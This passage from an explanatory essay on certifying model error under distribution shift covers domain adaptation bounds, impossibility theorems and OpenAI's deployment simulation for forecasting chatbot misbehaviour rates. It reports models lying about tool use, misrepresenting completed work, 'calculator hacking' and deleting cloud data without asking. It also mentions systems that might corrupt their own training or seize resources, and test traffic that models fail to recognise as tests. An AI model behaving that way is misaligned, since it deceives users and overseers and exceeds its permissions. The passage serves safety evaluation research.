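2. The rate at which h and h* disagree on the target is at most their rate on the source plus ½D, by the definition of D.
3. On the source, h and h* disagree at most as often as h errs plus as often as h* errs.
4. Adding these up gives R(P) + ½D, plus the source and target errors of h*, which together are λ.

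The bound doesn't require overlap, density ratios or even covariate shift. It also explains the design of domain-adversarial training, which is meant to make both R(P) and D small. A developer can estimate R(P) from labelled source data, and a simpler quantity related to D by training a domain classifier. If the classifier's error is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is never wrong.

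She cannot estimate λ without target labels, because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target, and she cannot identify h* without them either. Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small where people attempt adaptation. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group of users and adapted to a new user. If they all agree on what counts as spam, some filter works for everybody and λ is small. If the new user wants newsletters that the others discard, λ may be large, but the new user's unlabelled inbox might look the same as it would if they agreed.

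Using a different measure of distance does not solve this problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 groups of such bounds and marks 16 of them, including all those based on the Wasserstein distance, as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

The bound is also loose at realistic sample sizes. When Ben-David and colleagues estimate D from a finite sample, they add a correction that grows with the flexibility of the classifiers. For linear classifiers on nine features, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this correction alone is about 57 percentage points. With a million inputs from each, it is still about 7 points. The bound is therefore more useful as a guide to designing algorithms than as a certificate, even if we assume that λ is zero.

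### An exact match with a wrong classifier

The two normal distributions show how much error λ can contain. The source is N(0,1), the label is 1 when x is positive, and a classifier has learned this rule. The target is N(5,1). If the same rule holds there, nearly every target input has label 1, and the unchanged classifier is right. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0, it would still be wrong on only about two in ten million target inputs.

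Now the developer notices the shift and subtracts 5 from each target input, which makes the distributions match exactly. But the classifier then predicts 1 only when the original x exceeds 5, which is half the time, while the true label is almost always 1, so its error rate rises from almost zero to 50%.

For the family of classifiers that predict 1 above some cut-off, the bound has R(P) = 0, ½D of about 99 percentage points and λ = 0 before the transformation. Afterwards, R(P) and D are both 0 and λ is 50 points. The developer can observe R(P) and D but not λ, so the observable part of the bound falls from about 99 points to 0 while the true error rises by 50 points.

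Suppose instead that the labeling rule shifts with the inputs, as with the miscalibrated scanner, so that the target label is 1 when x exceeds 5. Subtracting 5 then corrects the shift exactly. The map 5 − x also turns N(5,1) into N(0,1), but it reverses every prediction. The table gives error rates on the target, with a third rule for comparison.

| True rule in the target | Unchanged classifier | After x − 5 | After 5 − x |
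|---|---|---|---|
| Label is 1 when x > 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Label is 1 when x > 5 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Label is 1 when x < 5 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in every row, so the developer cannot use them to work out which row she is in, however much she collects. She has to choose a column for some other reason.

Optimal transport selects x − 5, because that map moves inputs by a mean squared distance of 25, against 29 for 5 − x. This amounts to assuming that inputs moved as little as possible and kept their labels. The assumption is sensible for a scanner that has drifted, but the transport calculation can't check it. The round-trip test in image translation doesn't help either, since applying 5 − x twice returns every input unchanged.

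Aligning means and covariances can go wrong in more ways as the number of features grows, because once they match, any rotation of the standardised features preserves the match. With 100 features, a rotation has 4,950 free parameters, and the alignment gives no information about any of them.

Kouw and Loog give the example of predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol, with patients from Budapest as the source and patients from Long Beach, California, as the target. The two groups differ in age. Suppose the Californians are ten years older on average. A map that subtracts ten years from their ages would match the averages, but the model would then treat a 65-year-old as if she were 55. If the risk of heart disease depends on real age, the map discards correct information to make the data agree. Subtracting ten would be right only if, say, the Californian database had recorded everyone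 as ten years too old.

Developers face the same problem when they tune these methods, because they have to compare settings without target labels. For their smaller networks, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier, used its predictions to label the target inputs, trained a second classifier on those labels while adapting it back to the source, and tested it against the real source labels. This can detect a transformation that scrambles the classes, but it can't reliably detect one that swaps them. In the example, applying 5 − x in both directions recovers every source label even when it gets every target label wrong.

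### Different label frequencies

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar counterexample with uniform distributions. Before the transformation, a single rule classifies both domains perfectly. After the transformation, the distributions match, but the source and target errors of any classifier add up to 100%, so reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

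They also proved a more general result for two-class problems in which the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. If J_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions and J_Z the distance between the feature distributions, and J_Y is at least as large as J_Z, then

R(P) + R(Q) ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)².

The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a disease affects 50% of patients in the source and 90% in the target, the squared distance between the two label distributions, J_Y², is about 0.147. With perfectly matched features, the source and target error rates must then add up to at least 7.3%.

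A simple count gives a much higher floor in this case. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts "disease" equally often in both. But the true disease rates are 40 percentage points apart, so the classifier's error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40%. The same count explains the 50% error in the first row of the table, because label 1 accounts for half of the source and nearly all of the target.

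*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which learn invariant features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, because better alignment then worsens the joint error. The obvious repair is conditional distribution matching, which matches the features separately within each class. This requires the classes of the target inputs, which the developer does not know, so she has to guess them or make a further assumption about how the labels changed.

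Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training domain-adversarial networks on three sets of digits with different label frequencies. In their four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop training.

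### Lost information and missing support

In the scanner example the relation between input and label changed, but matching can also fail when covariate shift holds, as another counterexample from Johansson and colleagues shows. The inputs lie in a square divided into quadrants. Source inputs are in the upper left and lower right, target inputs are in the lower left and upper right, and the label is 1 in the upper half of the square in both domains. A developer wants to keep one coordinate as the feature. Either one has the same distribution in source and target, and either one predicts the source labels perfectly. In the target, the vertical coordinate still predicts every label correctly, but the horizontal one gets every label wrong. Covariate shift holds and an ideal invariant feature exists, but the source and target inputs do not overlap, so the developer cannot tell from the data which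 coordinate to keep.

They also point out that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the features. A feature may merge several kinds of input, and the mix of those kinds may differ between source and target. Suppose the features no longer distinguish the routine inputs from the hard ones in the earlier example. Source and target then match perfectly, every weight is 1, and the source failure rate of 1.7% looks like a valid estimate for deployment. The real rate is still 4.5%, but the matching has removed the information the tester needed to weight her results correctly.

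Johansson and colleagues replaced the bound of Ben-David and colleagues with a sum of three terms: the weighted source loss where the source has enough data, a penalty for target inputs where the source has too little, and a term for information lost in the features. The last term is zero if the original inputs can be recovered from the features, and otherwise it is unobservable, like λ. The penalty depends only on missing source data, so a target whose kinds of input all appear in the source needs no matching, even if the source contains others.

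They tested this by using all ten MNIST digits as the source and progressively removing digits from the target. A model trained on the source alone should handle such a target well. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed digits, because it forced the features of ten digits to match those of fewer digits. With MNIST-M as the target, it helped while the label frequencies were similar, but after they removed enough digits it did no better than training on the source alone. Keeping the learned features and refitting only the last step with target labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. So in this experiment the features had kept the relevant information, and the errors came from matching digits of one class with those of another.

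### Does a smaller measured distance mean better transfer?

Ganin and colleagues also tested a different method, the marginalised stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns features from which it can reconstruct corrupted inputs. On the Amazon reviews, these features improved transfer but made the product categories *easier* to tell apart than the raw data did. As Ganin and colleagues acknowledged, this seems to contradict the theory, although it doesn't strictly do so, because λ may have fallen by more than D rose. Adding domain-adversarial training reduced the measured distance and improved most of the results further. So a smaller distance sometimes accompanies better transfer, but a developer cannot infer the target error from the distance.

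The early successes also came mostly from benchmarks of digits and everyday objects. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tumour images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. They added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets and found that methods for using it, including domain-invariant training, had only limited success. The comparison predates today's large pretrained models, so it is better evidence about the original claims for matching than about what current systems could achieve.

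### A bound from disagreement

A defender of matching could accept all this and reply that a safety argument needs only a believable limit on the error, whether or not the distributions match. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives such a limit from unlabelled target data. The method keeps the classifier fixed and estimates how wrong it could be if the true labels followed a reasonably simple rule.

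They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the source and disagree with it on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. If the critic were the true labelling rule, this would be exactly the amount by which the classifier's error rises in deployment. The bound assumes that the true rule produces no larger discrepancy than the critic. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

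R(Q) ≤ R̂(P) + Δ̂ + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q) ),

where R̂(P) is the measured source error, Δ̂ is the critic's measured discrepancy, and n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target inputs used to measure them. With 10,000 of each, none of them used in training the critic, the last term is 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, far below the 57 points of the earlier correction.

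In the example with two normal distributions, the result depends heavily on which critics are allowed. If a critic may use only a single cut-off, the most damaging one always predicts 0. It disagrees with the classifier on half of the source and almost all of the target, which gives a discrepancy of 50 points. If a critic may predict 1 on an interval, one that does so from 0 to 2.5 agrees with the classifier on 99.4% of the source and disagrees on 99.4% of the target, so the bound rises to about 99%. Whether the tester certifies 50% or practically nothing therefore depends on how complicated she believes the truth might be.

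Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics on features from deep networks, citing earlier evidence that such simple functions can represent the ground truth well even under large shifts. Across many image benchmarks, their bound held in almost every case, including shifts that reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Methods that only estimate target accuracy usually overestimated it, and by more as the true accuracy fell. The few violations occurred with one type of learned representation, and Rosenfeld and Garg say they had expected these.

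This record is impressive, but it comes from benchmarks, and the 1 − δ covers only sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling terms, their assumption is equivalent to the bound, so anyone who doubts that the bound will hold for a new shift has the same reason to doubt the assumption. The bound also works poorly with matching. If features have the same distribution in source and target, every critic that uses them disagrees with the classifier equally often on both. The discrepancy is then zero for every such critic, and the bound falls to the source error, however wrong the classifier is on the target.

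### A certificate for shifts of limited size

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) certify a model's accuracy in advance against every shift up to a stated size, provided the shift consists of a known kind of transformation, such as a change in an image's brightness or hue. They apply random transformations of that kind to each input before passing it to the model.

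For example, suppose a hospital whose scanner may drift adds random noise with standard deviation s to each reading, both in testing and in deployment.

1. Pair each deployment case with a source case that has the same label and whose reading differs by some drift t.
2. After the noise, the two readings follow normal distributions with centres t apart. The probability of any event differs between them by at most 2Φ(t/2s) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. An error by the model is such an event, so this also limits the difference in its error rate.
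3. The limit rises ever more slowly as t grows. Its average over all pairs is therefore at most its value at the average drift.

If the average drift is at most ε, it follows that

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + 2Φ(ε/2s) − 1,

where both risks refer to the model with noise. With noise of 10 units and an average drift of at most 1 unit, the target risk is at most 4 percentage points above the source risk. The tester can estimate the source risk from labelled data and add an ordinary sampling margin. She needs no density ratios and no target data. More noise protects against larger drifts, but it also makes the model less accurate, so the tester has to balance the two.

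The guarantee covers a particular kind of conditional shift, in which labels move with their inputs. It does not cover a change in how common each label is, because paired points must have equal labels. The hospital must also justify ε, the bound on the Wasserstein distance between the labelled distributions. Unlabelled readings can prove that ε is too small, if the distance between the unlabelled distributions already exceeds it, but they can't prove that ε is large enough, because the pairing that gives this distance may match a healthy patient with a sick one. For a scanner, calibration records could provide the missing evidence.

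## The case for testing on deployment traffic itself

Weighting and matching both try to correct for differences between test data and deployment data. A developer who already runs a similar system can avoid most of the difference by drawing test inputs from that system's traffic. The density ratio is then close to 1 for nearly every input, so weighting loses little statistical precision. Suppose that after a release every kind of conversation becomes at most 25% more common or 20% less common. The mean squared weight is then at most 1.05, so 100,000 test conversations are about as informative as at least 95,000 drawn from the new deployment.

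This approach suits chatbots because the developer can obtain outcomes as well as inputs by running the new model on old conversations and grading its responses.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. To forecast how a candidate model X will behave, they use the traffic of an already deployed model Y:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form the "prefix", and drop whatever came after.
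2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each tracked kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, apply the same graders to X's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

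The method simulates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies in the prefix come from Y, so the simulation misses any change in how users would have responded to X. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. They used only de-identified conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts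 provide little evidence about those uses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They improved their pipeline after release and registered final forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding on a release first wants to know which problems will get worse. When the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's regular evaluation prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from the outcome-blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, where the simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases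 and the prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of category and release, with the median forecast off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

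The table compares these two forecasts with the outcome for six of the 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
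| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the repeated rates. If the graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[ K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p) ] / N,

where lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither forecast were really better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis got no support. The researchers also disclosed that they had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error flattered the simulation, and p was 0.20 before they corrected it.

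The average depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation was less accurate than the other forecast by the widest margins on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. On lying about tools, it was more accurate by nearly as much as it was less accurate on fabricated facts. Without calculator hacking, the two forecasts would have been almost equally accurate on average.

Williams and colleagues defend the method by pointing to the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation came closer to the true rate than a forecast of no change in eight of them, compared with three of the nine categories that changed less. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories selected this way. A developer also doesn't know before release which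 categories will change that much, so she cannot use this result to decide which forecast to trust.

The simulation did better than rates estimated from the regular evaluation prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not call this result confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. But calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective run on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment showed that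 the audit would have revealed it before release.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the new model receives different conversations from the old one, or because the model behaves differently in the test than in production on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running another simulation after release, with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own traffic. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replies to prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate in production. Then

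r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ].

In the first bracket, the model and test environment are the same and only the prefixes differ, so this difference measures the effect of a shift in inputs. In the second, the prefixes come from the same traffic and only the environment differs.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. Reweighting the conversations could not have removed that factor, because it came from a conditional shift introduced by the test.

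This is encouraging in one respect, since developers control their own test environments. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used in production, and they have since fixed the mismatch.

They also found a possible way to reduce the error from prefixes. They had drawn prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single deployment than between consecutive deployments. Prefixes from the newest traffic might therefore have given more accurate estimates, although changes to the system prompt during each deployment make this hard to establish.

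The factor of 2.5 comes from successive versions of one product over a few months. A release that gives the model new tools or attracts different users could change the conversations much more, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a release.

### Tools and later releases

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and online services. Developers can rarely restore those services to their earlier state, and if they let an unreleased model act on live services, the test may cause the harm it was meant to predict.

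The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to online services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge's failure to tell the continuations apart does not show that the simulated misbehaviour rates are right. In a separate comparison, however, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to simulate its own coding traffic inside OpenAI, and the misbehaviour rates in each category were similar to the real ones.

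OpenAI has continued to use the method. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, it re-simulated GPT-5.5's deployment from GPT-5.5's own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often in coding work than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside the company showed an increase similar in size to the forecast.

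However, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation pipeline too much. Step 5 holds the developer accountable for its forecasts, but it works only if the developer keeps the old measurement procedure until the results are in.

### A forecast and a bound

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives simulated results for 54,218 internal coding tasks. The graders flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (0.063%) as seriously objectionable, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks count as independent draws, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on GPT-6 Astra's rate is 0.084%. But this limit applies to the rate at which the graders would flag responses in the simulation, and the developer wants to know the rate in deployment. If the simulation understated that rate as badly as it did for calculator hacking, the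 deployment rate would be about 1.3%.

To turn the forecast into a certificate, the developer would have to bound both factors in the error decomposition. She might assume, for instance, that no kind of task becomes more than twice as common and that no true failure rate is more than three times the rate measured in the test environment. The bound would then be six times 0.084%, or about 0.5%. The simulation cannot establish either assumption before deployment.

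The developer has few independent past errors from which to set the limits. The 60 comparisons in the original study come from only three releases, and a fault in the pipeline can affect many categories at once. Even if the worst error in each release were an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, the next release would have a one-in-four chance of a worse error than any of the three. In practice, the distribution changes whenever she alters the pipeline, even to improve it.

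Testing on deployment traffic gives the developer a forecast for traffic like that of the recent past, and a record of how wrong such forecasts have been. That is more than most safety benchmarks offer, because nobody compares their scores with a rate in deployment. It is especially useful for common failures, since the study could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Tests built from real conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classed simulated traffic as a test about as rarely as it did real traffic.

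### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators do not have a company's private traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in each conversation. The resulting rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

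A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to separate very rare failures from common ones, but not to certify a rate.

Six categories connected with agentic work, in which the model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps, had multiplicative errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. The six include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

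WildChat seems well suited to importance weighting, since OpenAI can see its current traffic and could weight the public conversations to resemble it. Neither study reports trying this. Weighting might improve the forecasts for ordinary chat, where both datasets contain the same kinds of conversation in different proportions, but it would help less with agentic work. If tool-based tasks made up 0.5% of the public data and 20% of current traffic, each such conversation would need a weight of 40, and 100,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 11,600. Weighting could not make up for kinds of task missing from the public data.

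Outside evaluators would also need OpenAI's help to compute the weights. A company could publish the share of its traffic in each of several hundred categories without releasing any conversations, and evaluators could use those shares to make a rough correction. The mix of prompts within a category could still differ between the benchmark and the traffic, as it can for self-harm prompts.

Sheahan and Carroll recommend newer public datasets instead, with long conversations and tool use, which AI companies would check against their private data. The checks matter because an outsider who uses WildChat to forecast another company's failure rates has no production figures to compare with those forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies this way. For the 11 models that also appeared in a comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations,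 the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what to conclude from this, since both methods may mostly measure how often models make ordinary mistakes.

### Retraining on fresh data

Deployment simulation is meant to predict what a system will do after a shift. Another approach is to let the shift happen, collect data on what happens, and retrain the system. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that this makes distribution shift manageable when the stakes are low, meaning that no single decision or small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts.

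He compares the system with an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers would want, over a sequence of T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and the aligned model makes every later decision. The system's actual output at step t is y_t, and the aligned model's output would have been y*_t.

1. The cost of the system's decision at step t is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t).
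2. If the aligned model takes over after step t, its next output is y*_(t+1). So U_t(y_t) equals U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)).
3. When we add up the costs, the intermediate terms therefore cancel. The sum is U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T), which is the total loss from using this system instead of the aligned model throughout.
4. This sum is the system's regret, a quantity that the theory of online learning can limit. For convex losses, training by gradient descent keeps it to the order of ρ · k · √T, where ρ is the most that any one decision can cost and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data affect the system.

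The limit in the last step holds for any sequence of inputs. It does not require density ratios, overlap or similarity between past and future inputs, because the system keeps learning from the inputs it receives. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Delays in retraining greatly raise the limit on loss. Ignoring constant factors, a system that retrains after every decision loses at most 0.001ρ per decision over a million decisions. If retraining takes effect only after 1,000 decisions, the limit rises to ρ per decision, the same as if every decision went as badly as possible. Lowering it to 0.1ρ would take 100 million decisions.

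The main premise is that ρ times k is small compared with everything at stake. It does not hold if a system could corrupt its own training or seize resources before the next retraining. Christiano proposed low stakes as a simplified research problem, leaving the prevention of catastrophes as a separate one, and did not claim that the premise is true of the world.

The argument also needs an objective that scores decisions correctly, since retraining on wrong scores teaches the wrong behaviour. Christiano notes that even when every decision is minor, harm can build up through thousands of small changes that humans do not understand. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the limit is expected from experience rather than proven. Christiano argues that any weakness in the training method should also hold back the aligned model used for comparison.

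Where the premises hold, the developer gets a limit on the total loss accumulated during deployment, but no upper bound on the failure rate before release. If a hospital moves a pneumonia detector to a new site, retraining on confirmed diagnoses from that site should eventually correct it, but the detector will misread some scans in the meantime. The hospital might accept those errors if the tool only decides which scans a radiologist reads first, but it could hardly accept them if the tool sends patients home without anyone else checking their scans.

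## The case that no certificate holds without assumptions the data cannot check

Before release, a tester usually has labelled source data and, at best, unlabelled target data. Sceptics argue that no method can turn these into an upper bound on target risk without an assumption that the data cannot test. Most proofs of the theorems supporting this view describe two possible worlds that would give the tester the same data, and show that a model that does well in one does badly in the other.

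### Odd and even points

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that people make when they adapt a classifier to a new distribution:

1. Covariate shift holds.
2. The classifiers under consideration can barely distinguish source inputs from target inputs, so D is small.
3. At least one of those classifiers does well on both distributions, so λ is small.

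The error bound behind distribution matching guarantees that target error is not much higher than source error when its terms D and λ are both small. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition.

A line of 2,000 evenly spaced points illustrates why λ matters. Source inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points and target inputs only on the even-numbered ones. Each classifier is a single cut-off. Two cut-offs disagree on the stretch between them, and any stretch contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so ½D is 0.1 percentage points.

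Now suppose every source label is 0. The true rule might assign 0 to every point, or it might assign 0 to odd points and 1 to even points. The tester sees the same data in both cases, and covariate shift holds in both because a single rule governs the source and target distributions. But a classifier that is wrong on 10% of target inputs under one rule is wrong on 90% under the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so for any learning algorithm and any sample size, the target error is at least 50% at least half the time under one of the rules.

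Assuming covariate shift and a small λ is not enough either. Suppose the source inputs evenly cover the line from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, again on points that the source never hits. If their labels are 1, the classifier "always 1" is right on all of the target and 98% of the source. If their labels are 0, the classifier "1 below 0.97, otherwise 0" is right on all of the target and 99% of the source. A good joint classifier exists in both cases, but the tester can't tell which case holds.

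In a variant of this layout that concerns importance weighting in training, the source does cover the last 1%, with label 1 there. Weighting considers only that stretch and produces "always 1", while unweighted training produces "1 below 0.97", which makes fewer mistakes on the source. If the target labels are 1, the weighted classifier is always right and the unweighted one always wrong. If they are 0, the reverse is true. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that reweighting "cannot be trusted", since the tester has the same data in both cases. However, target labels of 0 would violate covariate shift, so this example shows only that weighting fails when the covariate shift assumption is false.

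The source and target inputs in the odd-and-even example do not overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing point a minute source probability would restore overlap without changing much. If the even points together made up a billionth of the source, their weights would be about a billion, and 10,000 tests would almost certainly include none of them.

These theorems are about learning, but the same construction limits certificates. Take any fixed classifier, and suppose a tester assumes only covariate shift and a small D. Her upper bound has to be valid under both rules, and she computes it from data that would look the same under both. It must therefore be at least as high as the larger of the two error rates, which is never below 50%. (Strictly, this holds with probability 1 − 2δ, since the certificate may fail with probability δ under each rule.)

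*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes a way to measure this kind of difficulty. The analyst assigns a starting probability to each possible true rule, updates these probabilities on the observed data, and calculates how much uncertainty about the target labels remains. The remaining uncertainty gives a lower bound on any learner's risk. In the odd-and-even example, two rules that are equally likely at the start remain so after any amount of data. The bound depends on the starting probabilities, which are themselves an assumption.

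### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Garg and colleagues (2022) showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy is in general no easier than improving it. A tester can work out the target accuracy of every classifier only if her labelled source data and unlabelled target data fully determine how outcomes depend on inputs in the target.

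Suppose two different relations between input and outcome both fit everything the tester could observe. Wherever the most likely outcome differs between them, a classifier can predict the one that is most likely under the first relation. That classifier is more accurate if the first relation is true than if the second is. No estimator of its accuracy can be correct in both cases, because it would have to return two different numbers from the same data.

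When covariate shift and overlap hold, the source data determine how labels depend on inputs in the target, which is why the weighting identity works. Without such an assumption, no estimator works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues still proposed a practical way to estimate target accuracy. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy, then use the share of target inputs above that threshold as the estimate. This method was more accurate than earlier estimators on many benchmarks. But if a model becomes confidently wrong after a shift, the estimate will be too high, and unlabelled data will not reveal the error.

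### Bounded weights are not enough

One might hope to escape these results by ruling out enormous weights. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed in 2012 that this does not help if the tester has to learn the weights from samples. Their theorem grants her four generous assumptions:

1. Covariate shift holds.
2. No weight is above 2.
3. Some classifier in a known family makes no errors on the target.
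4. The family has VC dimension 1. (The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, and 1 is very low.)

Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source inputs and t the number of unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the result as follows. For some such family, no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

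s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where ε + δ is below one half. With ε and δ both at 5% and a trillion possible inputs, the tester needs at least 894,000 samples. A trillion is a small number of possible inputs for a modern system. If a prompt consists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁶⁰ possible prompts, and the minimum is about 9 × 10²⁹ samples.

The proof makes the tester choose between only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1". Half of the possible inputs have the label 0 and the other half have the label 1, in no discernible pattern. The source contains all inputs equally often. The target contains only inputs from one of the halves, so the weights are 2 on that half and 0 on the other. One of the two classifiers is perfect on the target, and the tester has to work out which.

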